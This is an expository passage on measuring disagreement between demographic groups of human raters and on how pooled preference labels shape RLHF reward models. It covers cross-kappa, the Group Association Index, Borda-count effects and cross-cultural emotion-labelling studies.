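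Spearman's correction also assumes that errors are independent. As with alpha, a habit all the raters share, such as picking the longer response, looks like a common preference. Because the within-group figures are estimates, the normalised value can exceed 1 by chance, or vary widely when raters within a group barely agree. Wong and colleagues left the theory of its confidence intervals to later work and suggested using a bootstrap that resamples whole blocks of data until then.

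### The Group Association Index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned the comparison into a search for groups with a distinctive outlook. For each group they calculate a Group Association Index (GAI):

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

They mostly calculate the index by dividing alpha by cross-kappa. An index of 1 means that raters in a group agree with outsiders as much as with one another. In the example of two equal, unanimous groups, each has an index of 1.0/0.2 = 5. If the index is below 1, members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests that the group contains subgroups with different views. Comparing the highest group index on each dimension, such as age or region, helps show which dimension matters most when recruiting raters. This comparison needs some caution because the highest of eight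 noisy ratios tends to be larger than the highest of two.

Unlike normalised cross-kappa, the GAI accounts for only one group's reliability, so a group that rates consistently can appear to hold a distinctive view. Suppose devout and secular raters prefer exactly the same responses, but the devout raters never make mistakes and the secular raters record the wrong choice 20% of the time. Agreement is 1.0 among the devout raters, 0.36 among the secular raters and 0.6 between the groups. The GAI is then 1.67 for the devout group and 0.6 for the secular group, even though the majority in each group chooses the same response in every pair. Normalised cross-kappa is 1, the correct value for groups with identical preferences.

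The index becomes unstable when its denominator, agreement with outsiders, is close to zero. If agreement is 0.10 within a group and 0.05 with outsiders, the index is 2, but a sampling error of up to 0.03 in the denominator could move it anywhere from 1.25 to 5. One of the highest indices that Prabhakaran and colleagues report, 2.2 for raters over 50 in and around China, comes from a within-group alpha of 0.137 and cross-group agreement of 0.061, a difference of less than 0.08.

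The GAI is misleading when it falls below zero. In the example of the bereaved user, where 90% of devout raters choose the prayer and 90% of secular raters choose the advice, agreement is 0.64 within each group and −0.64 between them under random names. The GAI is therefore −1, below the baseline of 1, even though the groups are strongly opposed. Normalised cross-kappa is also −1, but it is read as a correlation, so that value correctly describes opposite preferences. A developer who reports the GAI should also report both of its components, and preferably the difference between them with a confidence interval.

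Prabhakaran and colleagues designed the method to work with other measures of agreement. One such measure is alpha calculated between the two groups' most common labels for each item. This suits a developer who plans to train on majority votes, because random mistakes rarely change the most common label when each group has many raters.

### Permutation tests

Agreement within a group would rarely equal agreement across groups exactly, even if background made no difference. Standard significance tests assume that labels are independent, but a rater's habits affect all of that rater's labels, and an item's difficulty affects every label on it.

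Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They keep every rater's labels and shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, so a devout rater's labels may be paired with a secular rater's profile. Each profile moves as a whole, which preserves the connections between age, gender and region in the pool. They then recalculate the coefficient, repeat this many times and count how often a shuffled value is more extreme than the real one. If background has nothing to do with the labels, the real value should be similar to a typical shuffled one.

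Their p-value is the share of shuffles whose values are farther from the median than the real value, on the same side. About 10% of groups with no real difference would therefore have a p-value below 0.05, and doubling it gives an ordinary two-sided p-value.

The power of the test depends more on the number of raters than on the number of labels. If three devout and three secular raters each judge 10,000 pairs, there are only 20 ways to choose which three count as devout. Even if the real division produced the highest agreement of all 20, it would do so by chance one time in 20. With ten raters in each group, there are 184,756 ways to divide them.

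Each shuffle should also include only raters who judged the same items. In preference datasets, raters in different countries often judge different prompts in different languages, so a shuffle across countries would mix differences between raters with differences between prompts.

A developer who tests many groups will find some significant differences by chance, about one in every 20 tests at the 0.05 level. Prabhakaran and colleagues report results both without a correction and with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. To apply it to m tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/m. That result and all those before it are significant. Suppose 20 tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The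 limits for the first three positions are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so only the first two results are significant after the correction.

No correction helps if the analyst tries many groupings and reports only the interesting ones. For this reason, Prabhakaran and colleagues chose not to explore more combinations of demographic traits.

### Regression with rater and item effects

Agreement coefficients don't show the direction of disagreement. Suppose devout and secular raters check the same chatbot replies for dangerous advice, and each group is unanimous. If the devout raters flag 20% of replies and the secular raters flag the same ones plus another 10%, cross-kappa is 0.74. If instead both groups flag the same 20% and each also flags a different 5%, cross-kappa is 0.73. The coefficients are almost identical, even though the secular raters are stricter in the first case and the two groups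 worry about different things in the second.

A mixed-effects regression can distinguish them. It models each label as the sum of several influences:

score = baseline + item effect + rater effect + group effect + random error

The item effect measures how dangerous a reply seems to raters in general. The rater effect measures how strict one person is, and the group effect measures how much stricter people of a given background are on average. An interaction term lets the group effect vary with the content. In the first case above, the secular raters would have a positive group effect. In the second, the group effect would be about zero, but interactions between group and topic could show where the groups differ.

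The model treats item and rater effects as draws from a common distribution, which pulls estimates based on few labels towards the average. A rater who flags four of their first five replies may be strict or may have received an unusually bad batch, so the model attributes part of the high rate to each. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models, using identifiers that link each rater's labels across the preference data.

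Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted models of this type to labels from 252 raters on 1,340 chatbot conversations. The raters made more than 100,000 overall judgements. An ordinary regression would treat these as independent and so greatly overstate the evidence about groups, some of which contained only ten people. Analysis of variance can account for clustering by rater or by conversation, but not for both when the clusters overlap.

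Neither gender nor ethnicity had a clear effect on its own, but combinations of them did. South Asian women, for example, were less likely than white raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were less likely to call it unsafe. An average over all women would largely hide both differences. Homan and colleagues also estimated the probability that each effect was large enough to matter, which is useful because trivial differences can look significant in a very large dataset.

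Before fitting the models, the researchers removed 31 raters as unreliable. Unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one warning sign, but they inspected each case by hand before deciding. Without that inspection, they could have removed a small group with a distinctive view before the analysis could detect it.

Models from educational testing separate the influences in a similar way. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) applied one to 50,000 social media comments that about 10,000 people had rated for ten aspects of hate speech. Alpha was about the same among Black raters, among white raters and in the whole pool, but the model's estimates showed that the groups applied different standards. For the typical Black rater, the odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted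 Black people as when an equally hateful comment targeted white people. For the typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Individuals varied widely in both groups, and many showed no tendency either way. Similar alphas within two groups therefore show only that members agree with each other to about the same degree in each group, not that both groups apply the same standard.

The analysis needs a change for preference labels. A strict rater may think poorly of both responses, but that cancels out when the task is to choose between them. Under random names the group effect will be zero however much the groups differ, because each group chooses "A" half the time. The model needs to include what the responses contain. One option is to extend the Bradley-Terry formula:

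log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + b × (x(A) − x(B))

Here x is 1 if a response contains religious language and 0 otherwise, and b measures how strongly a group prefers such language. If the two replies to the bereaved user are equally good in other respects, b is about 2.2 for the devout raters, 90% of whom choose the prayer, and −2.2 for the secular raters. A positive b for one group and a negative b for the other is much more informative than a low cross-kappa, because it identifies the feature on which the groups differ. But the analyst has to think of the feature first, whereas an agreement coefficient can detect a division between groups before anyone has identified its cause.

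### Whether groups read the question the same way

All these methods can show that two groups give different labels, but not whether the groups differ in their preferences or in how they read a word such as "helpful". Survey researchers and psychologists call a question invariant if people with the same underlying view answer it in the same way whatever group they belong to:

P(answer | view, group) = P(answer | view)

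A question shows differential item functioning when people who match on the underlying trait answer it differently depending on their group. To test an exam question, the analyst usually takes students from two groups with the same total mark and checks whether they do equally well on it. Matching raters in a preference task requires several questions about each pair of responses, such as which reply is more informative, which is more consoling and which is more helpful. For a pair made up of a prayer and a piece of advice, the analyst would select cases where a rater found the prayer more consoling and the advice more informative. If 70% of devout raters but only 30% of secular raters in those cases call the prayer more helpful, the groups are using "helpful" differently even though they see the replies in the same way.

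Two explanations remain. The secular raters may take "helpful" to mean "informative", or they may value consolation less. Asking both groups another question, such as which reply they would rather have received themselves, could help to separate these explanations. If both groups choose the prayer equally often, they probably differ over what "helpful" means. A developer could also give a random half of the raters an explicit definition of "helpful" and see whether the gap shrinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest interviews with 10 to 20 raters, which are likely the quickest way to discover a misreading that nobody anticipated.

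In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the ten hate-speech questions, using the human ratings as a fixed scale. All nine models were more likely to call a comment "hate speech" than their other answers would predict, but they were generally less likely to say that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. After reading the largest discrepancies, Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did and applied the general label more broadly.

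The models also agreed well (alpha = 0.758) on a five-point question about violence that wasn't working properly. A comment should have to be more violent to earn each higher answer, but the estimated thresholds for the answers were out of order, so the steps of the scale didn't have the intended meaning.

### How many raters each method needs

Most of these methods need several labels on the same comparison from raters whose backgrounds the developer knows.

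| Method | Minimum labels on a shared comparison | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group alpha | two from the group | group membership |
| Cross-kappa | one from each group | group membership |
| Normalised cross-kappa | two from each group | agreement within both groups well above zero |
| Group Association Index | two from the group, one from outside | cross-group agreement well above zero |
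| Permutation test | same as the coefficient it tests | full rater profiles, preferably dozens of raters |
| Mixed-effects regression | two, from any groups | rater identifiers, many raters per group, several labels from each |
| Differential item functioning | one, with several related questions | comparable cases from both groups |

These minimums are far below what a precise estimate requires. Suppose 300 comparisons each have one label from a devout rater and one from a secular rater, and the two agree on 60% of them. Chance-corrected agreement between the groups is then 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.11, not counting the uncertainty from which raters were chosen. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish 0.2 from 0.6, but not to detect a drop from 0.45 within groups to 0.40 between them.

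More labels per comparison make each group's average more reliable. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people score drawings by language models, uses a standard formula to decide how many to collect. If two raters' scores for the same drawing have a correlation of ρ, the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of at least 0.75 when k is 3(1 − ρ)/ρ, rounded up. If alpha is used as ρ, a group with an alpha of 0.45, roughly the figure for InstructGPT's raters, needs four labels per comparison, and a group with an alpha of 0.2 needs 12. The calculation applies to each group separately. For the pool of two opposed groups with an alpha of 0.6, the formula gives only two raters, and adding more would only measure the even splits more precisely.

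Whether to pay for more comparisons or more raters depends on the purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied a related problem, how to decide which of two AI models better matches human judgements. In its simulations, a test based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items, while a test that counted wins benefited more from extra items. For measuring differences between groups, it is usually better to pay for more raters, because extra labels from the same ten people provide little evidence about others of their background.

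Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed two datasets with many more ratings per item than most preference data. In one, 104 raters judged all 350 conversations. In the other, about 4,300 raters from eight world regions supplied roughly 24 labels per post, including at least three from each region. Even so, some combinations of age and ethnicity in the smaller dataset contained only two people, too few to analyse.

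A developer who can't afford to have a varied panel judge every comparison can use the panel for a random sample and collect a single label for each of the rest. Agreement coefficients can't use the single labels, but if the developer assigned comparisons to raters at random and kept the rater identifiers, a regression can estimate whether devout raters choose religious replies more often than secular raters do.

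## What random and systematic disagreement do to a reward model in theory

Standard training uses raters' labels but not their identities or backgrounds, so what a reward model learns about a pair of responses depends on the share of raters who chose each one. A developer can use that share to calculate the scores the model should end up with, and to see why two pools with the same alpha can produce very different chatbots.

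### From shares of labels to gaps in reward

Suppose a share q of raters choose reply A over reply B, and let g be the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss over these raters is

loss = −q × ln P(g) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − P(g))

where P(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A. The slope of this loss with respect to g is P(g) − q. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so P(g) = q, and solving for g gives

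g = ln(q/(1 − q))

This assumes plenty of labels and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

Two of the pools in the previous section had an alpha of 0.6. In one, every rater errs 11.3% of the time, so 88.7% choose the right response on each pair. The reward model therefore scores the right response higher by ln(0.887/0.113) = 2.06 and ranks every pair correctly. In the other pool, two equal groups make opposite choices on 40% of pairs. The reward model gives both responses in those pairs the same score, as it would if raters couldn't tell them apart.

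If one group makes up 90% of the pool, the gap on every contested pair is ln 9, or 2.2, in the majority's favour. The reward model then reverses the minority's order on 40% of all pairs, even though alpha is 0.86. Raters who all shared the same preferences but made errors 10% of the time would produce the same gap, so we cannot tell from the gap whether the pool has a dissenting minority or a modest error rate.

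Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This turns 90% agreement into 100%, and the gap between the two responses' rewards grows until something else in the training stops it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that reward models decisively favoured one response even where raters were divided, and more so after training on majority votes.

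The formula is exact only for a single pair. With three replies, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose 90% of raters rank them A, B, C and the other 10% rank them C, B, A. Each pair then splits 90 to 10, which requires a gap of 2.2. But if the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 2.2, the gap between A and C is 4.4. The best fit is about 1.6 between neighbours and 3.3 between A and C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a larger network does not necessarily remove this kind of misfit, because no set of scores could reproduce the shares.

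### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

A reward model that perfectly matched the share of raters preferring each response could still lead to a chatbot that only gives the majority's choice. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two responses that split raters 51% to 49%. The rewards differ by only 0.04, but a chatbot trained purely to maximise reward will always give the first response, as will best-of-N sampling.

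With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, given a weight of λ, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting the gap derived above gives the odds of A over B after training:

new odds = starting odds × (q/(1 − q))^(1/λ)

The table shows how often the chatbot would choose A over B if it started with no preference between them.

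| Raters who choose A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |

When raters lean the same way on many similar prompts, the chatbot shifts in that direction on all of them. If 60% of raters prefer advice to prayer in every conversation about grief, a chatbot trained with λ = 0.1 will almost never offer a prayer. Random errors favour prayer in some conversations and advice in others, so they largely cancel when the network generalises across similar prompts.

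The starting odds also matter, because an even split among raters leaves them unchanged. If the original chatbot gives advice 99 times for every prayer, two equal, opposed groups of raters produce a gap of 0, and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting odds were common in Llama-2-7B, an open language model, possibly because longer responses have much lower probabilities.

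They propose replacing the usual penalty with one that makes the chatbot give each kind of reply as often as raters prefer it. This preserves variety, but it would not necessarily please more people. Suppose 90% of users want advice and 10% want a prayer. If the chatbot gives replies in those proportions without knowing who is asking, it will disappoint 18% of users on average. If it always gives advice, it will disappoint the same 10% every time.

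### Why test accuracy can hide patterned errors

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta question fixed agreement thresholds using simulations that also show how a biased model can pass its tests. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and a correct label from a set of five. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones, which a real project would not have.

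When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because it had learned the true relationship and its correct predictions were marked wrong wherever the raters had erred. When the simulated raters overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, which could inflate its measured accuracy. This happened only at kappas below about 0.55 when the feature strongly predicted the label, but it could happen even at a kappa above 0.8 when the relationship was weak. Using alpha instead of kappa or changing the size of the dataset made little difference.

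Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels from the same raters, so they face the same problem. In the pool where everyone errs 11.3% of the time, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will match only 88.7% of the held-out labels. In the 90/10 pool, a reward model that ranks every contested pair as the majority does will match 96%, since it agrees with all raters on the uncontested pairs and with 90% of them on the contested ones. The second model scores higher even though it has learned to rank every contested pair against the preferences of a tenth of the raters.

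Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether their labels are related. If the disagreements are random, there should be no relation. They caution that the test can miss patterns, especially when few items have several labels. It also needs changing for two-way preferences, because a rater who disagrees with a choice of A must have chosen B, so the labels are always perfectly related. A regression on features of the responses, like the one in the previous section, could be used instead.

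### Borda count

Pooled labels can produce a ranking few people would expect when a prompt has three or more possible responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied preference learning with "hidden context", anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average vote share in head-to-head contests with the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each response any score.

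Suppose the bereaved user could receive plain advice, advice that ends with a prayer, or a prayer alone. Secular raters, who are 60% of the pool, rank the replies in that order. Devout raters put advice with a prayer first, the prayer alone second and plain advice last.

| Reply | Against plain advice | Against advice with a prayer | Against prayer alone | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
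| Advice with a prayer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Prayer alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Advice with a prayer gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer plain advice. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on which replies the developer included. If the prayer-only reply, which is nobody's first choice, were left out, plain advice would win 60 to 40. Secular raters could also change the result by falsely claiming to prefer the prayer-only reply to advice with a prayer. The mixed reply would then fall to 40%, and plain advice would win.

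Borda count also ignores how much a response matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the raters are well off, find the information slightly annoying, and each lose 1 point of benefit from it, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants would add 3.2 points per student on average. But the response that mentions them gets a fitted reward 1.39 lower than the one that doesn't, because four in five raters prefer the latter.

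Random disagreement does much less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fitted reward ranks responses by their average benefit if each rater's departures from the average view are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. A response that divides raters more than others do, as the prayer does, breaks this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

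### MaxMin-RLHF and minority groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a single reward model must be from what each group wants. For any pair, the pooled share choosing A is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by group size. If everyone in a 90% majority chooses A and no one in the 10% minority does, the pooled share is 90%, which is 10 percentage points from the majority's share and 90 from the minority's.

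Their theorem extends this to the reward model's parameters. It assumes unlimited data and a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. The distance between the fitted parameters and those that would suit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η)/(4D)

where η is the group's share of the pool, D is a cap on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups in a 90/10 pool, the bound is nine times as large for the minority as for the majority. A second theorem shows that a chatbot trained on the pooled reward must also fall short of one trained for the group, by an amount that grows as the penalty for leaving the starting model weakens.

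Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which is accurate in the narrow sense that one score cannot match two groups that want different things. The theorem does not determine what the chatbot should do when groups disagree. They propose training the chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. To find the groups, they start with several reward models, assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's labels, retrain each model on its assigned raters' labels and repeat. This requires rater identifiers but no demographic data.

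They tested the theory with raters simulated by GPT-4. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, while its accuracy on the majority's rose from 67% to 72%. Their test gave the two groups equal weight, so overall accuracy fell from 69% to 57%. If the test data had contained the same 10:1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would have stayed at 69%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the drop for the minority.

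Maximising the reward of the worst-off group can please fewer users overall. If 90% of users want advice, 10% want a prayer and both groups care equally, the rule leads to a chatbot that gives each reply half the time. This pleases half of all users, whereas always giving advice would please 90%. Small groups also have as much influence as large ones, so the result depends heavily on how the developer divides people into groups.

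### How much benefit pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility users can lose when a developer learns from comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy the method produces. With a distortion of 2, users could get half the average utility that the best policy would give them.

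They assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and that the user's choices between responses follow a Bradley-Terry model based on those utilities. A parameter β measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. If a user would choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. They analyse one prompt at a time and let the number of comparisons grow without limit.

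When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

which is 2.34 when β is 4.6. To see why, suppose 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, and the majority leans slightly the other way because it cares so little. These effects balance, and every pair of responses splits 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for the others, but nothing in the labels identifies it.

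RLHF and DPO can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues showed that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of both methods is at most the square of the same expression, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β. The bad cases arise when raters mostly compare responses that the chatbot can hardly ever give. The fitted scores are then accurate for common comparisons but can misorder two responses that raters seldom saw together. It is an open question whether having raters compare the chatbot's own typical responses would prevent this.

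Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Because it doesn't give each response a score, it can handle preferences that no set of scores fits.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, then used the ratings to measure the loss directly. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. A method that could give different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Coffee is probably an easier test than replies to a mourner, where one group may strongly dislike what another finds comforting.

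### What more data and better noise models can fix

More data solves the problem of random error. If each rater errs at random on 11.3% of pairs, a majority of three is wrong on 3.5% and a majority of five on 1.2%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which random noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, though somewhat less closely.

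Extra labels from the same pool, however, make a minority's preference less likely to prevail. On a contested pair in the 90/10 pool, a single label goes against the minority 90% of the time, a majority vote of three labels 97% of the time, and a majority vote of five 99% of the time.

A better noise model can help when some raters are more careful than others. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of Bradley-Terry that estimate each rater's reliability and give less weight to inconsistent raters. But a minority rater in the 90/10 pool agrees with the majority on only 60% of pairs, the same rate as someone who judges one pair in five and guesses on the rest. Such a model would therefore give even a careful minority rater little weight.

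*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) explains that Crowd-BT, one of these reliability models, can also detect raters who systematically give reversed answers and correct for them, which is useful against sabotage. On a dataset made up only of contested pairs, an honest minority rater would look like a saboteur, and the model would count each of that rater's choices as evidence for the opposite one. The labels alone don't determine which group is "reversed", because changing the sign of every score and every rater's reliability leaves the fit unchanged. The model therefore needs a further assumption, such as that most raters are honest.

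*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) offers a more suitable model, which estimates a shared ranking and how each judge systematically departs from it. The model can distinguish a careless judge from one with different tastes, but it requires a record of who gave each label.

Without that information, pairwise labels can be ambiguous. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The obvious compromise is B in the first population and A in the second, but no number of anonymous comparisons can show which population the developer has. A full ranking from each rater would show it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences requires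 rankings of at least three responses. OpenAI's raters supplied this kind of information for InstructGPT by ranking up to nine responses, but a loss computed pair by pair doesn't use it.

Forced choices add another ambiguity because raters cannot record ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split in two-way labels reflects unrecorded ties, lasting differences between people, or both. Allowing ties would help resolve this ambiguity. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also recommends richer feedback than two-way labels where groups differ systematically.

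Knowing who the raters are makes better methods possible. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a developer who must serve everyone with one policy should average the reward across types of user, which requires some information about the raters. If the chatbot also has data on which groups a user belongs to, it can give different users different replies. Brodkey and colleagues proved that a single policy can then achieve the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. Where nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the chatbot is free to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1, meaning almost no loss.

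A developer who serves groups differently also has to check the results for each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swapped the two figures would be wrong about both groups but still match the overall figure of 50% exactly.

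## Emotion, safety and offensiveness labels from raters of different backgrounds

Theory can show how disagreement between groups of raters affects a reward model, but not how large that disagreement is among real people. The best measurements come from tasks other than preference labelling, in which people from several countries or demographic groups judged emotions, the safety of chatbot conversations or the offensiveness of social media posts. Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2024, when researchers were developing the methods. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have looked more closely at how much a person's background explains their labels.

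### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues introduced cross-kappa and a dataset to try it on. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched videos of people's faces and answered yes or no for each of 30 emotions and for "unsure". The dataset contains 3.9 million of these answers, but they come from about 127,000 viewings of 38,499 videos, with at most two raters per video in each city.

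The table gives Cohen's kappa within each city, then cross-kappa between each pair of cities, with the normalised value in brackets.

| Label | Mexico City | Kuala Lumpur | Budapest | Mexico City–Budapest | Kuala Lumpur–Budapest | Mexico City–Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.46 (0.97) | 0.53 (0.85) | 0.52 (0.92) |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.50 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.85) |
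| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.06 (0.28) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.01 (−0.04) | −0.03 (−0.06) |
| Shame | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 (2.15) | 0.08 (0.34) | 0.21 (2.31) |
| "Unsure" | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47 (0.87) | 0.17 (0.25) | 0.25 (0.39) |

Raters in all three cities mostly agreed on which faces showed anger and sadness. For contentment, raters agreed fairly well within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur, but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. A developer who hired raters only in Kuala Lumpur would get a kappa of 0.64 and would not learn that people elsewhere would see contentment in different faces.

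The ratings of awe show why the within-city figures are needed. Cross-kappa for awe between Mexico City and Budapest is only 0.08, but two raters from the same city hardly agreed more. Normalising by within-city agreement gives 0.69, so most of the disagreement comes from how hard awe is to recognise. The normalised values above 2 for shame mean little, because raters in Mexico City barely agreed with each other about shame.

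Kuala Lumpur accounts for most of the divergence. Over all 31 labels, the median normalised value is 0.86 between Mexico City and Budapest, 0.74 between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and 0.48 between Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. Culture may not fully explain this. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other more than raters in the other two cities did on all 31 labels, and they also diverged on "unsure", which isn't an emotion. A shared way of filling in the form could produce both patterns. Wong and colleagues warn in general terms that unusually high agreement in one pool can indicate collusion or oversimplified guidelines. The word "contentment" could also have contributed to the divergence if it suggested different things to raters with different first languages.

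Raters in Budapest labelled 27,666 of the videos and raters in Kuala Lumpur only 13,422, so the within-city agreement figures rest partly on different videos. Wong and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they attribute the differences in agreement strictly to the raters, on the grounds that the videos, platform and form were the same. The observed disagreement in cross-kappa avoids this problem because it compares labels for the same video.

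### Emotion studies that changed the items or the language

In *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States*, Okur, Alyuz and colleagues (2018) had five experts from the United States and five from Turkey label the same 14 hours of data from Turkish ninth-graders working on an online mathematics platform. The experts marked the students as satisfied, bored or confused. Alpha was 0.47 among the US experts, 0.59 among the Turkish experts and 0.38 across the two countries.

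If the last figure pools all ten experts, as its label suggests, it understates the gap, because 20 of the 45 possible pairs are of experts from the same country. Assuming chance disagreement was about the same throughout, agreement between a US and a Turkish expert must have been about 0.26, which gives a normalised value of roughly 0.5.

Okur and colleagues also repeated the calculation with only the three experts in each country who agreed most. Alpha rose to 0.56 and 0.63 within the countries but only to 0.40 across them. Screening raters for agreement with their colleagues made each group look more reliable but did little to increase agreement between the groups.

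Agreement cannot show that the Turkish experts were right about the Turkish students, because only the students knew whether they were bored. The US experts may also have missed things the students said or read in Turkish, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of culture and language.

*The Many Faces of Anger* (Javadi and Lim, 2021) reports an alpha of 0.252 for North American videos of anger and related emotions and 0.076 for Persian ones. Ten raters from each culture, all living in Canada, labelled only videos from their own culture. This makes the comparison weaker than the previous one, because the gap between the alphas could come from the videos alone. The Persian clips all came from films and television series, while the North American ones included talk shows, reality television and video blogs. Most of the North American clips showing disgust were reactions to food, while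 the Persian ones showed disgust at other people, which is harder to recognise.

In *CuLEmo*, Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the content fixed but changed the language along with the raters. They wrote 400 questions in English of the form "How would you feel when...?" and translated them into five other languages. At least five native speakers in each of six countries then chose one of five emotions or "neutral". When asked about failing to tip a waiter, most raters in the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose guilt, while most in Germany and the United Arab Emirates chose neutral.

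The most common answers in two countries matched least often for Germany and India, on 29% of the questions, and most often for Germany and the Emirates and for Ethiopia and the Emirates, on 55%. These percentages are not corrected for chance. The most common answer was neutral for 87% of the questions in Germany and 58% in the Emirates, so these two countries would match on at least half of the questions by chance. Their 55% is equivalent to a kappa below 0.1, so it reflects little more than how often neutral was the most common answer in both countries.

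Germans may have weaker feelings about these events, or they may be more reluctant to choose an emotion when a form doesn't require one. Comparing majority answers can't show which explanation is right. The study also can't show how often cultures differ in everyday life, because Belay and colleagues looked for events that would provoke different reactions.

For *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) had three language models predict how speakers of seven languages would react to thousands of scenarios, then explicitly selected those for which the predictions differed between languages. Native speakers then labelled these. Japanese raters chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 text scenarios, compared with an average of 207 across the seven languages.

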